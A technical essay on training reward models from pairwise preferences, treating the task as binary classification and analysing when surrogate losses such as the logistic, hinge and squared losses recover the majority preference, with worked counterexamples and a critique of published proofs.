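# Reward modelling as binary classification: surrogate losses and when they recover the sign of preferences

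## From a comparison of two responses to a classification problem

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers of large language models train reward models because they need far more judgements than people can give. The training data are comparisons in which a rater reads a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. The rater may be a person or, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes, a strong language model with a suitable prompt. Training pushes the rewards of picked responses above those of rejected ones.

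The trained reward model is then used in place of the rater. Its simplest use is best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also describes rejection sampling, where the top-scoring responses become new training data, and reinforcement learning, where the language model is updated to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training a reward model on comparisons and then using it for reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

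Predicting which of two responses a rater will pick is a binary classification problem, for which statisticians have a well-developed theory. Tang, Guo and colleagues made this connection explicit for language-model alignment in *Generalized Preference Optimization* (February 2024), drawing on classification theory from the 2000s. They focused mainly on direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In these methods, a response's score depends on how much more probable the language model makes it than a fixed reference model does. The classification argument is the same for these scores as for those from a separate reward model.

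### One comparison as a labelled example

Write y₁ and y₂ for the two responses and r for the reward model. The input to the classifier is the prompt together with the ordered pair (y₁, y₂). The label is +1 if the rater picked y₁ and −1 if the rater picked y₂. The prediction is the score gap,

t = r(y₁) − r(y₂),

and the sign of the gap is the decision. A positive gap is a bet on y₁, a negative gap a bet on y₂. Multiply the gap by the label and the result is positive exactly when the bet comes off.

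Preference datasets often store a winner and a loser instead of a label, which is equivalent. The label times the gap is r(y₁) − r(y₂) if y₁ won and r(y₂) − r(y₁) if y₂ won, so it is always the winner's reward minus the loser's.

Tang and colleagues point out that classification does not require the prediction to be a difference of two rewards. A classifier could take both responses together and return any number. The difference form is used because the reinforcement learning that follows requires a separate reward for each response.

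Raters disagree, so the label is partly random. The preference probability, η, is the probability that a rater picks y₁ over y₂, given the prompt and both responses. Suppose the prompt asks why the sea has tides, y₁ is short and clear, and y₂ is longer and more thorough. If 70 raters in 100 would pick y₁, then η = 0.7. If the dataset has only one label for this pair, that label is +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and it doesn't reveal η. Swapping the responses changes η to 0.3 and flips the sign of the gap, so their order doesn't affect anything that follows.

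The best decision on this pair is a positive gap, which agrees with the rater 70% of the time, while a negative gap agrees 30% of the time. In general, a positive gap is right with probability η and a negative one with probability 1 − η. A positive gap is therefore more likely to be right when 2η − 1 is above zero, so the best classifier predicts the sign of 2η − 1, and its accuracy on the pair is max(η, 1 − η). Predicting the wrong sign lowers accuracy by |2η − 1|, which is 0.4 here. When η = 1/2, both signs are equally accurate.

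Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for prompts with two responses and show that the ceiling for a whole population of pairs is the average of max(η, 1 − η). If half the pairs had η = 0.7 and the other half η = 0.95, no model could agree with new raters more than 82.5% of the time. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the ceiling. Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, made the same point about classifiers generally, noting that an error rate of 0.2 can be excellent if the two classes overlap heavily but very poor if they are almost separable.

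### Why training uses a stand-in

The 0-1 loss is 1 when the predicted sign is wrong and 0 otherwise. Its average over comparisons is the error rate, so the obvious way to reduce errors is to minimise this average directly.

Gradient descent can't minimise the 0-1 loss because it uses the slope of the loss to decide which way to adjust each parameter. On the tides pair, the expected 0-1 loss is 0.7 for every negative gap and 0.3 for every positive gap, so moving the gap from −0.5 to −0.49 doesn't change the loss. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) give this flatness as the reason that first-order optimisation fails. Methods that don't use slopes face a different problem. Minimising the number of errors on a training set is typically NP-hard, as Zhang (2004) notes in *Statistical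 Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*.

The remedy is a surrogate loss: a function f of the label times the gap that has a usable slope and that people minimise in place of the 0-1 loss. The best known in reward modelling is the logistic loss,

f(u) = ln(1 + e^(−u)),

also called the Bradley-Terry loss after a statistical model of comparisons that leads to it. Others include the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u), and the squared loss, (1 − u)². Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, even used an evolutionary search to find a function for this role. The classical literature prizes convex surrogates because, with a predictor that is linear in its parameters, they make the entire training problem convex and therefore tractable. A neural network loses that benefit, since the loss is convex in the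 gap and generally not in the network's weights. The slope is what remains.

Now fix one pair and average the surrogate over the label. With probability η the label is +1 and the loss is f(t); with probability 1 − η it is −1 and the loss is f(−t). The average is the conditional risk,

η f(t) + (1 − η) f(−t).

The expected loss over all comparisons is the average of this quantity over pairs. If the predictor is unrestricted, so it can assign any gap to any pair regardless of the others, then minimising the expected loss is equivalent to minimising the conditional risk on each pair separately. Much of the theory therefore studies the conditional risk of a single pair as a function of t.

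The curve takes these values for the logistic loss with η = 0.7. In the last column, we give ties half credit, as Wills and colleagues do.

| Gap t | Loss if y₁ wins, f(t) | Loss if y₂ wins, f(−t) | Conditional risk | Expected 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.474 | 0.824 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.356 | 1.206 | 0.611 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.949 | 0.3 |

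At a gap of −0.5, the slope of the conditional risk is about −0.32, so gradient descent raises the gap past zero to the correct side. Zhang gives the gap that minimizes the risk as ln(η/(1 − η)), which is about 0.85 for this pair, and the minimum risk as −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η), which is 0.611.

The bottom row shows that a lower surrogate loss does not always go with a better decision, even on one pair with the label probabilities known exactly. A gap of 3 has the right sign and a loss of 0.949, while a gap of −0.5 has the wrong sign and a loss of only 0.824. A very large gap has a high loss because 30% of raters pick y₂. Any guarantee therefore has to concern losses at or near the minimum.

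### Fisher consistency and classification calibration

Around 2000, machine-learning researchers usually justified surrogates by observing that they lie above the 0-1 loss, so lowering the surrogate also lowers an upper bound on the error. Lin objected that minimising an upper bound is quite different from minimising the function itself, especially when the bound is loose. Lin instead proposed a criterion from estimation theory, where a procedure is Fisher consistent if applying it to the entire population, rather than a sample, returns the quantity being estimated. In classification the relevant quantity is a sign, so a surrogate is Fisher consistent if its minimiser, with unlimited data and an unrestricted predictor, also minimises the 0-1 loss. This means that the minimising gap must have the sign of 2η − 1 on every pair with η different from 1/2. Tang and colleagues call this property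 "Bayes consistency". The logistic loss meets the requirement on the tides pair, since 0.85 is positive.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, state the condition in a form that does not require a minimiser to exist. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, the lowest conditional risk over gaps that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly larger than the lowest conditional risk over all gaps. With the logistic loss and η = 0.7, these two risks are 0.693, attained at a gap of zero, and 0.611. The difference is 0.082, so any gap whose conditional risk is less than 0.082 above the optimum has the right sign.

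Calibration is more useful than Fisher consistency, which describes only the exact minimiser, a point no training run reaches. Calibration also rules out wrong-signed gaps whose conditional risk is arbitrarily close to the infimum. The sigmoid loss, one of Bartlett and colleagues' examples, shows the difference. It is 1 − tanh(ku) for a positive constant k, and at η = 0.7 its conditional risk is 1 − 0.4 tanh(kt). This falls towards 0.6 as the gap t grows but never reaches it, so there is no finite minimiser whose sign one could check. (Lin gets round this by allowing infinite gaps.) Yet every gap at or below zero has a conditional risk of at least 1, far above 0.6, and the loss is calibrated.

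Papers use these terms differently. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "Fisher consistency" for the statement about minimisers and uses "classification calibration" for an inequality that bounds the excess 0-1 risk in terms of the excess surrogate risk. The excess 0-1 risk is the amount by which a model's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. The difference in wording rarely matters for convex surrogates of this kind. Cheng and Duchi note that, for these surrogates, if either consistency or such an inequality holds, so does the other.

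Another meaning of "calibration" causes more confusion. Classification calibration is a property of a loss function, but *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models, uses the word for whether a trained model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), is the usual way to turn a gap t into a probability, and it converts a gap of 3 into 0.95. The true probability for the tides pair is 0.7, so that prediction is poorly calibrated in this second sense, even though the gap has the right sign.

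Иoth Fisher consistency and classification calibration assume an unrestricted predictor. Mohri and Zhong (2026) criticize this assumption in *Mind the Gap* because a real reward model belongs to a limited family of neural networks, and the classical definitions guarantee nothing about the best member of such a family.

### One pair, many pairs, and the use of the scores

"The minimiser recovers the sign of preferences" can mean at least two things, and neither is enough to determine whether the reward model is fit for its purpose.

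For a single pair, the gap can take any value, η is the only fact about raters that matters, and the theory from the 2000s fully determines which losses recover the sign. A reward model is more constrained, because its scores for three responses determine all three gaps between them. If raters favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores gets all three signs right, whatever the loss. Tang and colleagues state the sign result for a general predictor that takes both responses as input. For a reward model that scores each response separately, they only conjecture that some of the result carries over in practice, for instance where the Bradley-Terry assumption roughly holds.

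Whether the size of the gaps between scores matters depends on how the scores are used. Best-of-N sampling needs only their order. If the sign is right on every pair in the sample, the top-scoring response is the one that would win a majority of raters against each of the others. In reinforcement learning, the size of the gaps matters too. Training usually maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The solution, as Tang and colleagues write it, multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a normalising constant, where r is the response's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model finds the two tides answers equally likely. With a gap of 0.85, the trained model gives the short answer 2.3 times as often as the long one, and with a gap of 3 it does so 20 times as often. Both gaps have the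 correct sign, so a measure of accuracy does not distinguish them.

In direct preference optimisation, a correct sign means that training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. Wills and colleagues point out that this can happen while both responses become less likely.

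## Proof for a single pair: when the minimiser has the right sign

For the logistic loss, the minimising gap is ln(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when η is above 1/2. Wills and colleagues prove Fisher consistency for preference data this way, by solving for the minimiser and checking its sign. Few other losses have a minimiser this easy to write down, and some of the losses Alfano and colleagues searched over are small neural networks. A proof that covers these losses has to start from general properties of f.

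Alfano and colleagues offer such a proof in an appendix. They claim that the surrogate loss and the 0-1 loss have the same minimiser when f is "decreasing (or convex)". Neither condition is sufficient, but the argument is short and mostly right, and adding one condition fixes it.

### Comparing a gap with its mirror image

Fix one pair with preference probability η and write C(t) for the conditional risk:

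C(t) = η f(t) + (1 − η) f(−t).

Now replace t with −t. The two losses trade places, so C(−t) = η f(−t) + (1 − η) f(t). Subtract the second expression from the first. The terms in f(t) have the coefficient η − (1 − η), which is 2η − 1, and the terms in f(−t) have the same coefficient with a minus sign. This gives the swap identity:

C(t) − C(−t) = (2η − 1)(f(t) − f(−t)).

The argument so far holds whatever the shape of f. The first factor depends only on the raters and the second only on the loss. If η > 1/2 and f is strictly decreasing, then for every positive gap t the first factor is positive and the second is negative, so C(t) < C(−t).

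For the tides pair, η = 0.7. With the logistic loss, f(0.5) is 0.5 lower than f(−0.5), so changing the gap from −0.5 to 0.5 lowers the conditional risk by (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.5 = 0.2, from 0.824 to 0.624.

When η is above 1/2, a negative gap therefore cannot be the minimiser, because the corresponding positive gap does better. Alfano and colleagues conclude that the minimiser must be positive. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out positive gaps when η is below 1/2.

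### What the comparison leaves open

A minimiser that isn't negative may still be zero. The swap identity doesn't rule this out, because at t = 0 it reduces to 0 = 0. A gap of zero is a tie between the two responses. With half credit for ties, a tie scores 50% on a pair where the right sign would score 60% or 70%, so a loss whose minimiser is zero fails to recover the preference.

The proof also assumes that a minimiser exists, which is not always true. With the logistic loss and unanimous raters (η = 1), the conditional risk is f(t), which keeps falling as the gap grows, so it has no finite minimiser. For any η other than 1/2, the sigmoid loss has no finite minimiser either, and neither does a simpler case that Lin mentions, f(t) = −t, whose conditional risk −(2η − 1)t has no lower bound.

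The missing minimiser is the lesser problem, since in these three examples the risk falls as the gap moves in the right direction. For a strictly decreasing f, minimising the risk can fail to recover the right sign only when the gap is at or near zero. Suppose η is above 1/2 and some sequence of negative gaps has conditional risks approaching the lowest possible value. Reversing the sign of a gap of size t would lower its risk by (2η − 1)(f(−t) − f(t)). Since no risk can go below the lowest possible value, these reductions must shrink to zero. But f(−t) − f(t) increases with t, so the reductions can shrink to zero only if the gaps do too.

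### A convex, strictly decreasing loss that produces ties

Trouble does arise there. Take the loss

f(t) = −t for t ≤ 0, and f(t) = 0.5(e^(−t) − 1) for t > 0.

Left of zero its slope is −1. Just right of zero its slope is −0.5, and it flattens out from there. The slope is always negative, so f is strictly decreasing, and the slope never goes down as t increases, so f is convex. (The loss dips below zero for positive t. Adding 0.5 everywhere makes it non-negative and doesn't move any minimiser.)

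Suppose that 60 raters in 100 would pick y₁. For positive gaps t, the conditional risk is 0.3(e^(−t) − 1) + 0.4t, and its slope, 0.4 − 0.3e^(−t), is always greater than 0.1. For negative gaps, the risk is −0.6t + 0.2(e^t − 1), and its slope, 0.2e^t − 0.6, is always below −0.4. The risk therefore falls as t increases towards zero and rises after that, so its minimum is at t = 0.

| Gap t | Conditional risk at η = 0.6 | Conditional risk at η = 0.75 |
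|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.221 | 0.326 |
| −0.2 | 0.084 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.026 | −0.018 |
| 0.41 | 0.062 | −0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | −0.023 |

The swap identity holds throughout the table. At η = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.139 lower at a gap of 0.5 than at −0.5, and 0.058 lower at 0.2 than at −0.2. A gap of zero gives a lower expected loss than any of these four gaps.

For general η, the slope of the conditional risk just to the right of zero is 1 − 1.5η. This is negative only when η is above 2/3, so a positive gap improves on a tie only in that range. At η = 0.75, for example, the minimiser is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. By symmetry, the minimiser is a tie for every η from 1/3 to 2/3. An unrestricted predictor that minimised the loss perfectly would get the tides pair right, since 0.7 is just above 2/3, but would tie every pair on which the majority is two to one or smaller.

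The kink at zero causes this. If we start from a tie and raise the gap by a small amount s, the loss falls by about 0.5s for each of the 60 raters who pick y₁ and rises by s for each of the 40 who pick y₂. The total loss rises by about 40s − 30s = 10s, because each rater in the majority counts for half as much. More generally, if the loss has steepness a just left of zero and b just right of it, raising the gap lowers the total loss when ηb > (1 − η)a, or equivalently when η > a/(a + b). Without a kink, a = b and the threshold is 1/2, as it should be. Here a = 1 and b = 0.5, so the threshold is 2/3.

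A kink in the other direction, with the loss steeper on the right, does no harm if the loss is strictly decreasing, because each member of the majority then counts for more. This is somewhat reassuring about the experiments of Alfano and colleagues, who build their losses from simple increasing functions with the sign reversed. Several of these functions have a kink at exactly zero. One is the square root of the positive part of t, which is flat on the left and very steep on the right, so its kink is harmless. A convex loss can't have a harmless kink, though, because its slope never becomes more negative from left to right.

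Bartlett and colleagues published a counterexample of this kind in 2006, eighteen years before the appendix it contradicts. Their loss is e^(−2t) for t ≤ 0 and e^(−t) for t > 0. It is strictly convex and strictly decreasing, so the claim would still be false if it required strict convexity. The loss has steepness 2 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, which again gives ties from 1/3 to 2/3.

Such losses can easily arise. Someone who wanted to penalise wrong orderings twice as heavily as the loss rewards right ones might well put the change of slope at zero, where right turns into wrong. But the change causes a problem only at zero. If it were at a gap of 0.1 or −0.1 instead, the loss would still be differentiable at zero.

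Smoothness alone isn't enough either. Let f(t) = −0.5t³ for positive t and f(t) = −1.5t³ for negative t. This loss is strictly decreasing and differentiable everywhere, but its slope at zero is zero. The conditional risk is (1.5 − 2η)t³ for a positive gap t and (2η − 0.5)s³ for a negative gap of size s. At η = 0.6 these are 0.3t³ and 0.7s³, both positive, so the minimiser is zero again. The same holds for every η strictly between 1/4 and 3/4. Above 3/4 the risk falls without limit as the gap grows. Zero would still be the minimiser at η = 0.6 if we replaced the right-hand branch with a decreasing curve that lies above it and levels off, so the failure doesn't depend on the loss being unbounded below. The cause is the same imbalance as before, but here it is three to one and appears in the cubic terms, because the slope at zero is zero on both sides.

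### The slope condition

Both counterexamples fail at zero, so the repair concerns the slope there. If f is differentiable at zero, the conditional risk is too, and its slope is

C′(0) = η f′(0) − (1 − η) f′(0) = (2η − 1) f′(0).

If f′(0) is negative and η is above 1/2, this slope is negative, so a small enough positive gap has a lower risk than a tie. The swap identity already rules out negative gaps, so any minimiser must be positive.

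Together, strict decrease and the slope condition also imply classification calibration, which doesn't require a minimiser to exist. The risk of wrong-signed gaps could approach the lowest possible value only if the gaps approached zero. The loss is differentiable at zero and therefore continuous there, so the risk would approach C(0), which is strictly above the lowest possible value. This result covers the sigmoid loss, for instance.

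Lin gave this result in the 2001 technical report and published it in *Statistics & Probability Letters* in 2004. The theorem assumes that the loss f satisfies f(t) < f(−t) for every positive t, and that f′(0) exists and isn't zero. (The first assumption rules out a positive slope, so f′(0) must be negative.) If the expected surrogate loss then has a global minimiser, possibly an infinite one, the minimiser has the sign of 2η − 1 on almost every pair with η ≠ 1/2. Lin's proof takes the two steps in the opposite order, first using the slope to show that the minimiser isn't zero and then applying the swap identity to the minimiser and its mirror image. The appendix by Alfano and colleagues includes the swap step but not the slope step.

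The first assumption is weaker than strict decrease. The squared loss (t − 1)² starts to rise once the gap passes 1, but (t − 1)² − (t + 1)² = −4t, so each positive gap still has a smaller loss than the negative gap of the same size. Lin weakens the assumption further in a second theorem, which requires this comparison only for gaps up to some positive size a, provided that any gap above a has a larger loss than a and any gap below −a has a larger loss than −a. Both terms of the conditional risk are then larger at any gap above a than at a, and larger at any gap below −a than at −a, so the minimiser lies between −a and a, where the original argument applies.

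This allows some odd losses. One example is f(t) = 1 − t for t ≤ 1 and f(t) = 10(t − 1) for t > 1. The loss is 20 for a gap of 3 in the right direction but only 4 for a gap of 3 in the wrong direction. Even so, the minimiser has the right sign for every η other than 1/2. At η = 0.7 the minimiser is 1, because the risk falls as t increases to 1 and rises after that.

The slope condition is sufficient but, in general, not necessary. Lin points out that it serves only to rule out zero as a minimiser, which can be done in other ways. The 0-1 loss is not differentiable at zero but still recovers the sign. A smooth example is 1 − tanh(t³), which has zero slope at zero. Its conditional risk is 1 − (2η − 1)tanh(t³), which falls steadily as the gap moves in the right direction. Unlike the earlier cubic loss, it falls exactly as much from 0 to t as it rises from 0 to −t, for every t > 0.

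### For convex losses, the condition is exact

Convexity removes these exceptions. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and f′(0) is negative. The loss need not be decreasing, or differentiable anywhere else. The tools already introduced are enough to check both directions.

For the "if" direction, let f be convex with f′(0) negative, and let η be above 1/2. The conditional risk C(t) is a weighted sum of f(t) and f(−t), both convex, so it is convex too and lies on or above its tangent at zero. That tangent has negative slope, (2η − 1)f′(0), so to the left of zero it is above C(0), and so is the curve. The lowest risk for a zero or negative gap is therefore C(0). Because the slope at zero is negative, some small positive gap has a strictly lower risk, as calibration requires. Convexity makes the swap identity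 unnecessary here.

For the "only if" direction there are three ways to violate the condition, and each breaks calibration.

- If f has a kink at zero, it is steeper on the left than on the right, or rises faster on the right than on the left. At η = 1/2 the conditional risk then has a V shape with its point at zero. A slightly larger η tilts the V a little, but not enough to move the point, so zero is still the minimiser for some η above 1/2.
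- If f′(0) = 0, then C′(0) = 0 for every η. A convex function has its minimum wherever its slope is zero, so the loss gives a tie on every pair.
- If f′(0) is positive, then C′(0) is positive for η above 1/2, and the risk is lower to the left of zero. The loss favours the response that fewer raters would pick.

The kinked losses above give ties for η between 1/3 and 2/3. A smaller kink gives a narrower range. If the steepness is 1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, ties occur only between about 0.474 and 0.526. Under the theorem this is still a failure, but in practice it would do very little harm, because all the affected pairs are close to evenly split.

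### Testing "decreasing (or convex)"

The table applies these results to ten losses. The last column gives the minimising gap for a pair on which 60% of raters pick y₁, so a loss whose minimiser has the right sign should have a positive entry.

| Loss f(t) | Convex | Strictly decreasing | Slope at zero | Minimising gap at η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + e^(−t)), logistic | yes | yes | −0.5 | 0.41 |
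| max(0, 1 − t), hinge | yes | no | −1 | 1 |
| (t − 1)², squared | yes | no | −2 | 0.2 |
| 1/(1 + e^t)², Savage | no | yes | −0.25 | 0.41 |
| 1 − tanh t, sigmoid | no | yes | −1 | none (risk keeps falling as t grows) |
| the kinked loss above | yes | yes | −1 left, −0.5 right | 0 |
| the cubic loss above | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| max(0, −t) | yes | no | −1 left, 0 right | 0 |
| t² | yes | no | 0 | 0 |
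| e^t | yes | no | 1 | −0.20 |

A convex loss does not always give the minimiser the right sign. The loss t² is equal at t and −t, so the labels have no effect and every pair is a tie. The loss e^t is also convex, but it reverses every sign. The loss doesn't need to be decreasing, as the squared loss (1 − t)² shows, and the kinked loss shows that being convex and strictly decreasing isn't sufficient. In all ten rows, the minimiser has the right sign exactly when the derivative of the loss at zero exists and is negative.

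The loss max(0, −t) is zero for a right ordering and equals the size of the gap for a wrong one. Every positive gap has a smaller loss than the negative gap of the same size, so the loss satisfies Lin's first assumption. But its conditional risk is (1 − η)t for t > 0 and η|t| for t < 0, so the minimum is at zero for every η strictly between 0 and 1. Here b = 0, so the threshold a/(a + b) is 1. Even if 99 raters in 100 agreed, the best gap would be zero, because a gap in their favour would increase the loss from the one dissenter without reducing the loss from the other 99.

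Alfano and colleagues present their argument as a summary of the classification view in Tang and colleagues, who state the missing condition. Tang and colleagues warn that not every convex function gives a valid loss, and they assume f′(0) < 0 throughout. Their appendix gives a sign theorem for convex, continuously differentiable losses with a negative slope at zero, and they refer readers elsewhere for the proof. They explain the result intuitively by saying that f falls at zero, so its minimiser lies to the right. The result instead depends on the conditional risk falling at zero, which differentiability guarantees. A falling f is not enough, since the kinked loss also falls on both sides of zero.

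Tang and colleagues also word their theorem slightly too narrowly for their own list of losses. The hinge loss has a kink at a gap of 1, so it isn't continuously differentiable. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem still covers it, because their condition only concerns the loss's behaviour at zero. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss as convex, but it always lies between 0 and 1, and a bounded convex function on the whole line must be constant. Lin's theorem doesn't require convexity, and it covers all six losses, since each has a negative slope at zero and is smaller at a positive gap than at the negative gap of the same size.

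Direct preference optimisation multiplies the gap by a positive constant β before applying f, which multiplies the slope at zero by β and leaves it negative. Other methods subtract a required margin γ from the gap, so the loss becomes f(t − γ) and the condition becomes f′(−γ) < 0. The logistic loss meets this condition for any margin because its slope is negative everywhere. The loss max(0, −t) fails without a margin because it has no derivative at zero, but it meets the condition for any γ > 0 because its slope at −γ is −1.

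### RePO's convex-envelope argument

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, propose training a language model directly on comparisons with the loss max(0, γ − t), where the gap t is the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. A comparison stops affecting training once its gap exceeds γ. They argue for this loss partly on the theoretical ground that it is more closely related to the 0-1 loss than the logistic loss is.

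That relation depends on the convex envelope, which for a function on an interval is the largest convex function that never exceeds it there. Wu and colleagues show that on the interval from −a to b, the envelope of the 0-1 loss that is 1 for a negative gap t and 0 otherwise is max(0, −t)/a. This is correct. The envelope falls in a straight line from 1 at −a to 0 at zero and stays at 0 after that. The bounded interval matters because the line gets flatter as a grows, and on the whole real line the envelope is zero everywhere.

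They then argue that minimising the envelope is equivalent to minimising the 0-1 loss, and conclude that their loss inherits the "global optimality" of the 0-1 loss while the logistic loss does not. The proof compares the envelope and the 0-1 loss at a single value. Both are at their lowest from 0 to b, so they have the same minimisers. This comparison is the relevant one when all raters agree on a pair. When raters disagree, the quantity to minimise is an average of f(t) and f(−t), which the proof doesn't cover.

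At η = 0.6 on the interval from −1 to 1, the expected 0-1 loss is 0.6 for negative gaps and 0.4 for positive ones. The envelope of this expected loss falls in a straight line from 0.6 at −1 to 0.4 at zero and is flat from there, so positive gaps are among its minimisers. But training can't use this envelope, because constructing it requires knowing which response the majority prefers. Training instead averages the envelope of the 0-1 loss over the observed labels. This average is a V with height 0.6 at −1, 0 at zero and 0.4 at 1, so its only minimiser is a tie. By the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, neither max(0, −t) nor max(0, −t)/a is calibrated.

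The equivalence survives disagreement if a tie counts as correct, but this reading isn't useful. The 0-1 loss in the envelope theorem counts a gap of zero as correct whichever response won, so a model that gave every response the same score would have an error rate of zero. On every pair with mixed labels, a tie would minimise both the expected 0-1 loss and the expected envelope. Wu and colleagues start from a different formula, one minus the sign of the product of the label and the prediction, which gives a tie half the full penalty if the sign of zero is zero. Under that formula, a tie no longer minimises the expected 0-1 loss, so the two losses have different minimisers.

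The method works in theory because of its margin. With γ above zero, max(0, γ − t) is a hinge loss whose kink is at γ instead of zero. It is convex and has slope −1 at zero, so it is calibrated. Take γ = 0.5, the default that Wu and colleagues recommend, and η = 0.6. Between −0.5 and 0.5 the conditional risk is 0.5 − 0.2t. It falls from 0.5 at a tie to 0.4 at a gap of 0.5 and rises after that, so the minimiser is 0.5 and the sign is right. But this loss is no longer the envelope, because at a gap of zero it equals γ, which is above the 0-1 loss in the theorem. The sign guarantee applies to the loss the method uses, and the envelope result applies to a different function.

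Lin shows that the hinge loss is, up to rescaling, the tightest convex upper bound on the 0-1 loss. To prove this, Lin takes any convex upper bound that satisfies the slope condition, draws its tangent at zero and replaces the tangent with zero wherever it is negative. The result is a rescaled hinge that lies on or below the original loss. So the tightest convex upper bound recovers the sign, unlike the tightest convex lower bound. This is consistent with a general result from Bartlett and colleagues that any non-negative calibrated loss can be multiplied by some constant so that it lies on or above the 0-1 loss, with ties counted as errors. This is impossible for max(0, −t), because every multiple of it is zero at a tie.

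The link with the logistic loss counts against the envelope for the same reason. Wu and colleagues motivate their loss as the limit of SimPO, an earlier method with a logistic loss and a margin, as the constant β goes to infinity. If we set the margin to zero and divide the logistic loss by β to keep its scale fixed, the minimising gap is ln(η/(1 − η))/β. At η = 0.6 this is 0.41 for β = 1 and 0.041 for β = 10. The gap has the right sign for every finite β, but as β grows it shrinks towards zero, which is the tie that max(0, −t) gives.

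Losses without a margin occur in practice. Wu and colleagues include γ = 0 among the values they test. Alfano and colleagues list RRHF, a 2023 method whose pairwise loss is max(0, −t) with length-normalised log-probabilities. RRHF also has a term that makes the winning response more likely. On a pair where most raters pick y₁, that term favours y₁ more often than y₂ and may be enough to break the tie, so we can't infer what RRHF learns from the result for the pairwise loss alone.

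## What the minimiser encodes beyond the sign, and how the Bradley-Terry loss follows

The logistic, squared and hinge losses all correctly give the tides pair a positive gap, but the gaps are 0.85, 0.4 and 1 respectively. The sign shows which response most raters prefer. Depending on the loss, the size may also show how large that majority is.

### The minimising gap for each loss

Where f is differentiable, the slope of the conditional risk is ηf′(t) − (1 − η)f′(−t). Setting this to zero and rearranging gives

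f′(−t)/f′(t) = η/(1 − η).

The right-hand side is the odds that a rater picks y₁, which are 7 to 3 for the tides pair. The left-hand side depends only on the loss. For the logistic loss, f′(t) = −1/(1 + e^t) and the ratio is e^t, so the minimising gap is ln(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds. For the exponential loss e^(−t), which is used by the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, the ratio is e^(2t), so the gap is half the log-odds. For the squared loss (t − 1)², the ratio is (1 + t)/(1 − t), so the gap is 2η − 1.

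To simplify the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^t)², let p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), the sigmoid of the gap t. The loss is then (1 − p)² if y₁ wins and p² if y₂ wins, which is the squared error of a predicted probability. Its average, η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p², is lowest at p = η, so the minimising gap is again the log-odds, log(η/(1 − η)).

Without the squares, the same expressions give the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^t). This loss is a rescaled version of the earlier 1 − tanh(ku) and has no finite minimiser.

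The hinge loss has a kink, so it needs a separate argument. For t between −1 and 1, its conditional risk is 1 − (2η − 1)t, which falls as t rises if η is above 1/2. Above 1, only the raters who pick y₂ add to the loss, and the risk is (1 − η)(1 + t), which rises with t. The minimiser is therefore 1 for every η strictly between 1/2 and 1.

| Loss f(t) | Minimising gap for η > 1/2 | η = 0.7 | η = 0.9 | η as a function of the gap |
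|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + e^(−t)), logistic | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.85 | 2.20 | 1/(1 + e^(−t)) |
| e^(−t), exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.42 | 1.10 | 1/(1 + e^(−2t)) |
| (t − 1)², squared | 2η − 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | (1 + t)/2 |
| max(0, 1 − t)², truncated squared | 2η − 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | (1 + t)/2 |
| 1/(1 + e^t)², Savage | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 0.85 | 2.20 | 1/(1 + e^(−t)) |
| max(0, 1 − t), hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
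| 1/(1 + e^t), sigmoid | none finite | – | – | none |

On nearly even pairs, the smooth losses with finite minimisers differ only in scale. Tang and colleagues expand f around zero and find that, for small gaps, a smooth convex loss behaves like a rescaled squared loss. If f″(0) is positive, the same expansion gives a minimising gap of about (2η − 1) × |f′(0)|/f″(0). For the logistic loss this is 2(2η − 1), which gives 0.2 at η = 0.55 (the exact value is 0.201) but 1.6 at η = 0.9 (the exact value is 2.20). The choice of loss therefore matters most where raters largely agree.

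### Reading the preference probability back from the gap

Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, solve the minimum condition for η instead of t:

η = f′(−t)/(f′(−t) + f′(t)).

They prove that, for a differentiable loss, this is the only consistent way to interpret gaps as probabilities, though it may be ambiguous where the loss is flat. The interpretation works if the right-hand side is strictly increasing in t, so that each probability corresponds to only one gap. For the sigmoid loss, the two slopes are always equal, so the formula gives 1/2 at every gap.

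Applying the sigmoid function to a reward gap therefore recovers the preference probability η for only some losses. If a model minimises the exponential loss perfectly on a pair with η = 0.9, its reward gap t is 1.10, and the sigmoid of 1.10 is 0.75. The correct formula for this loss, 1/(1 + e^(−2t)), gives 0.9.

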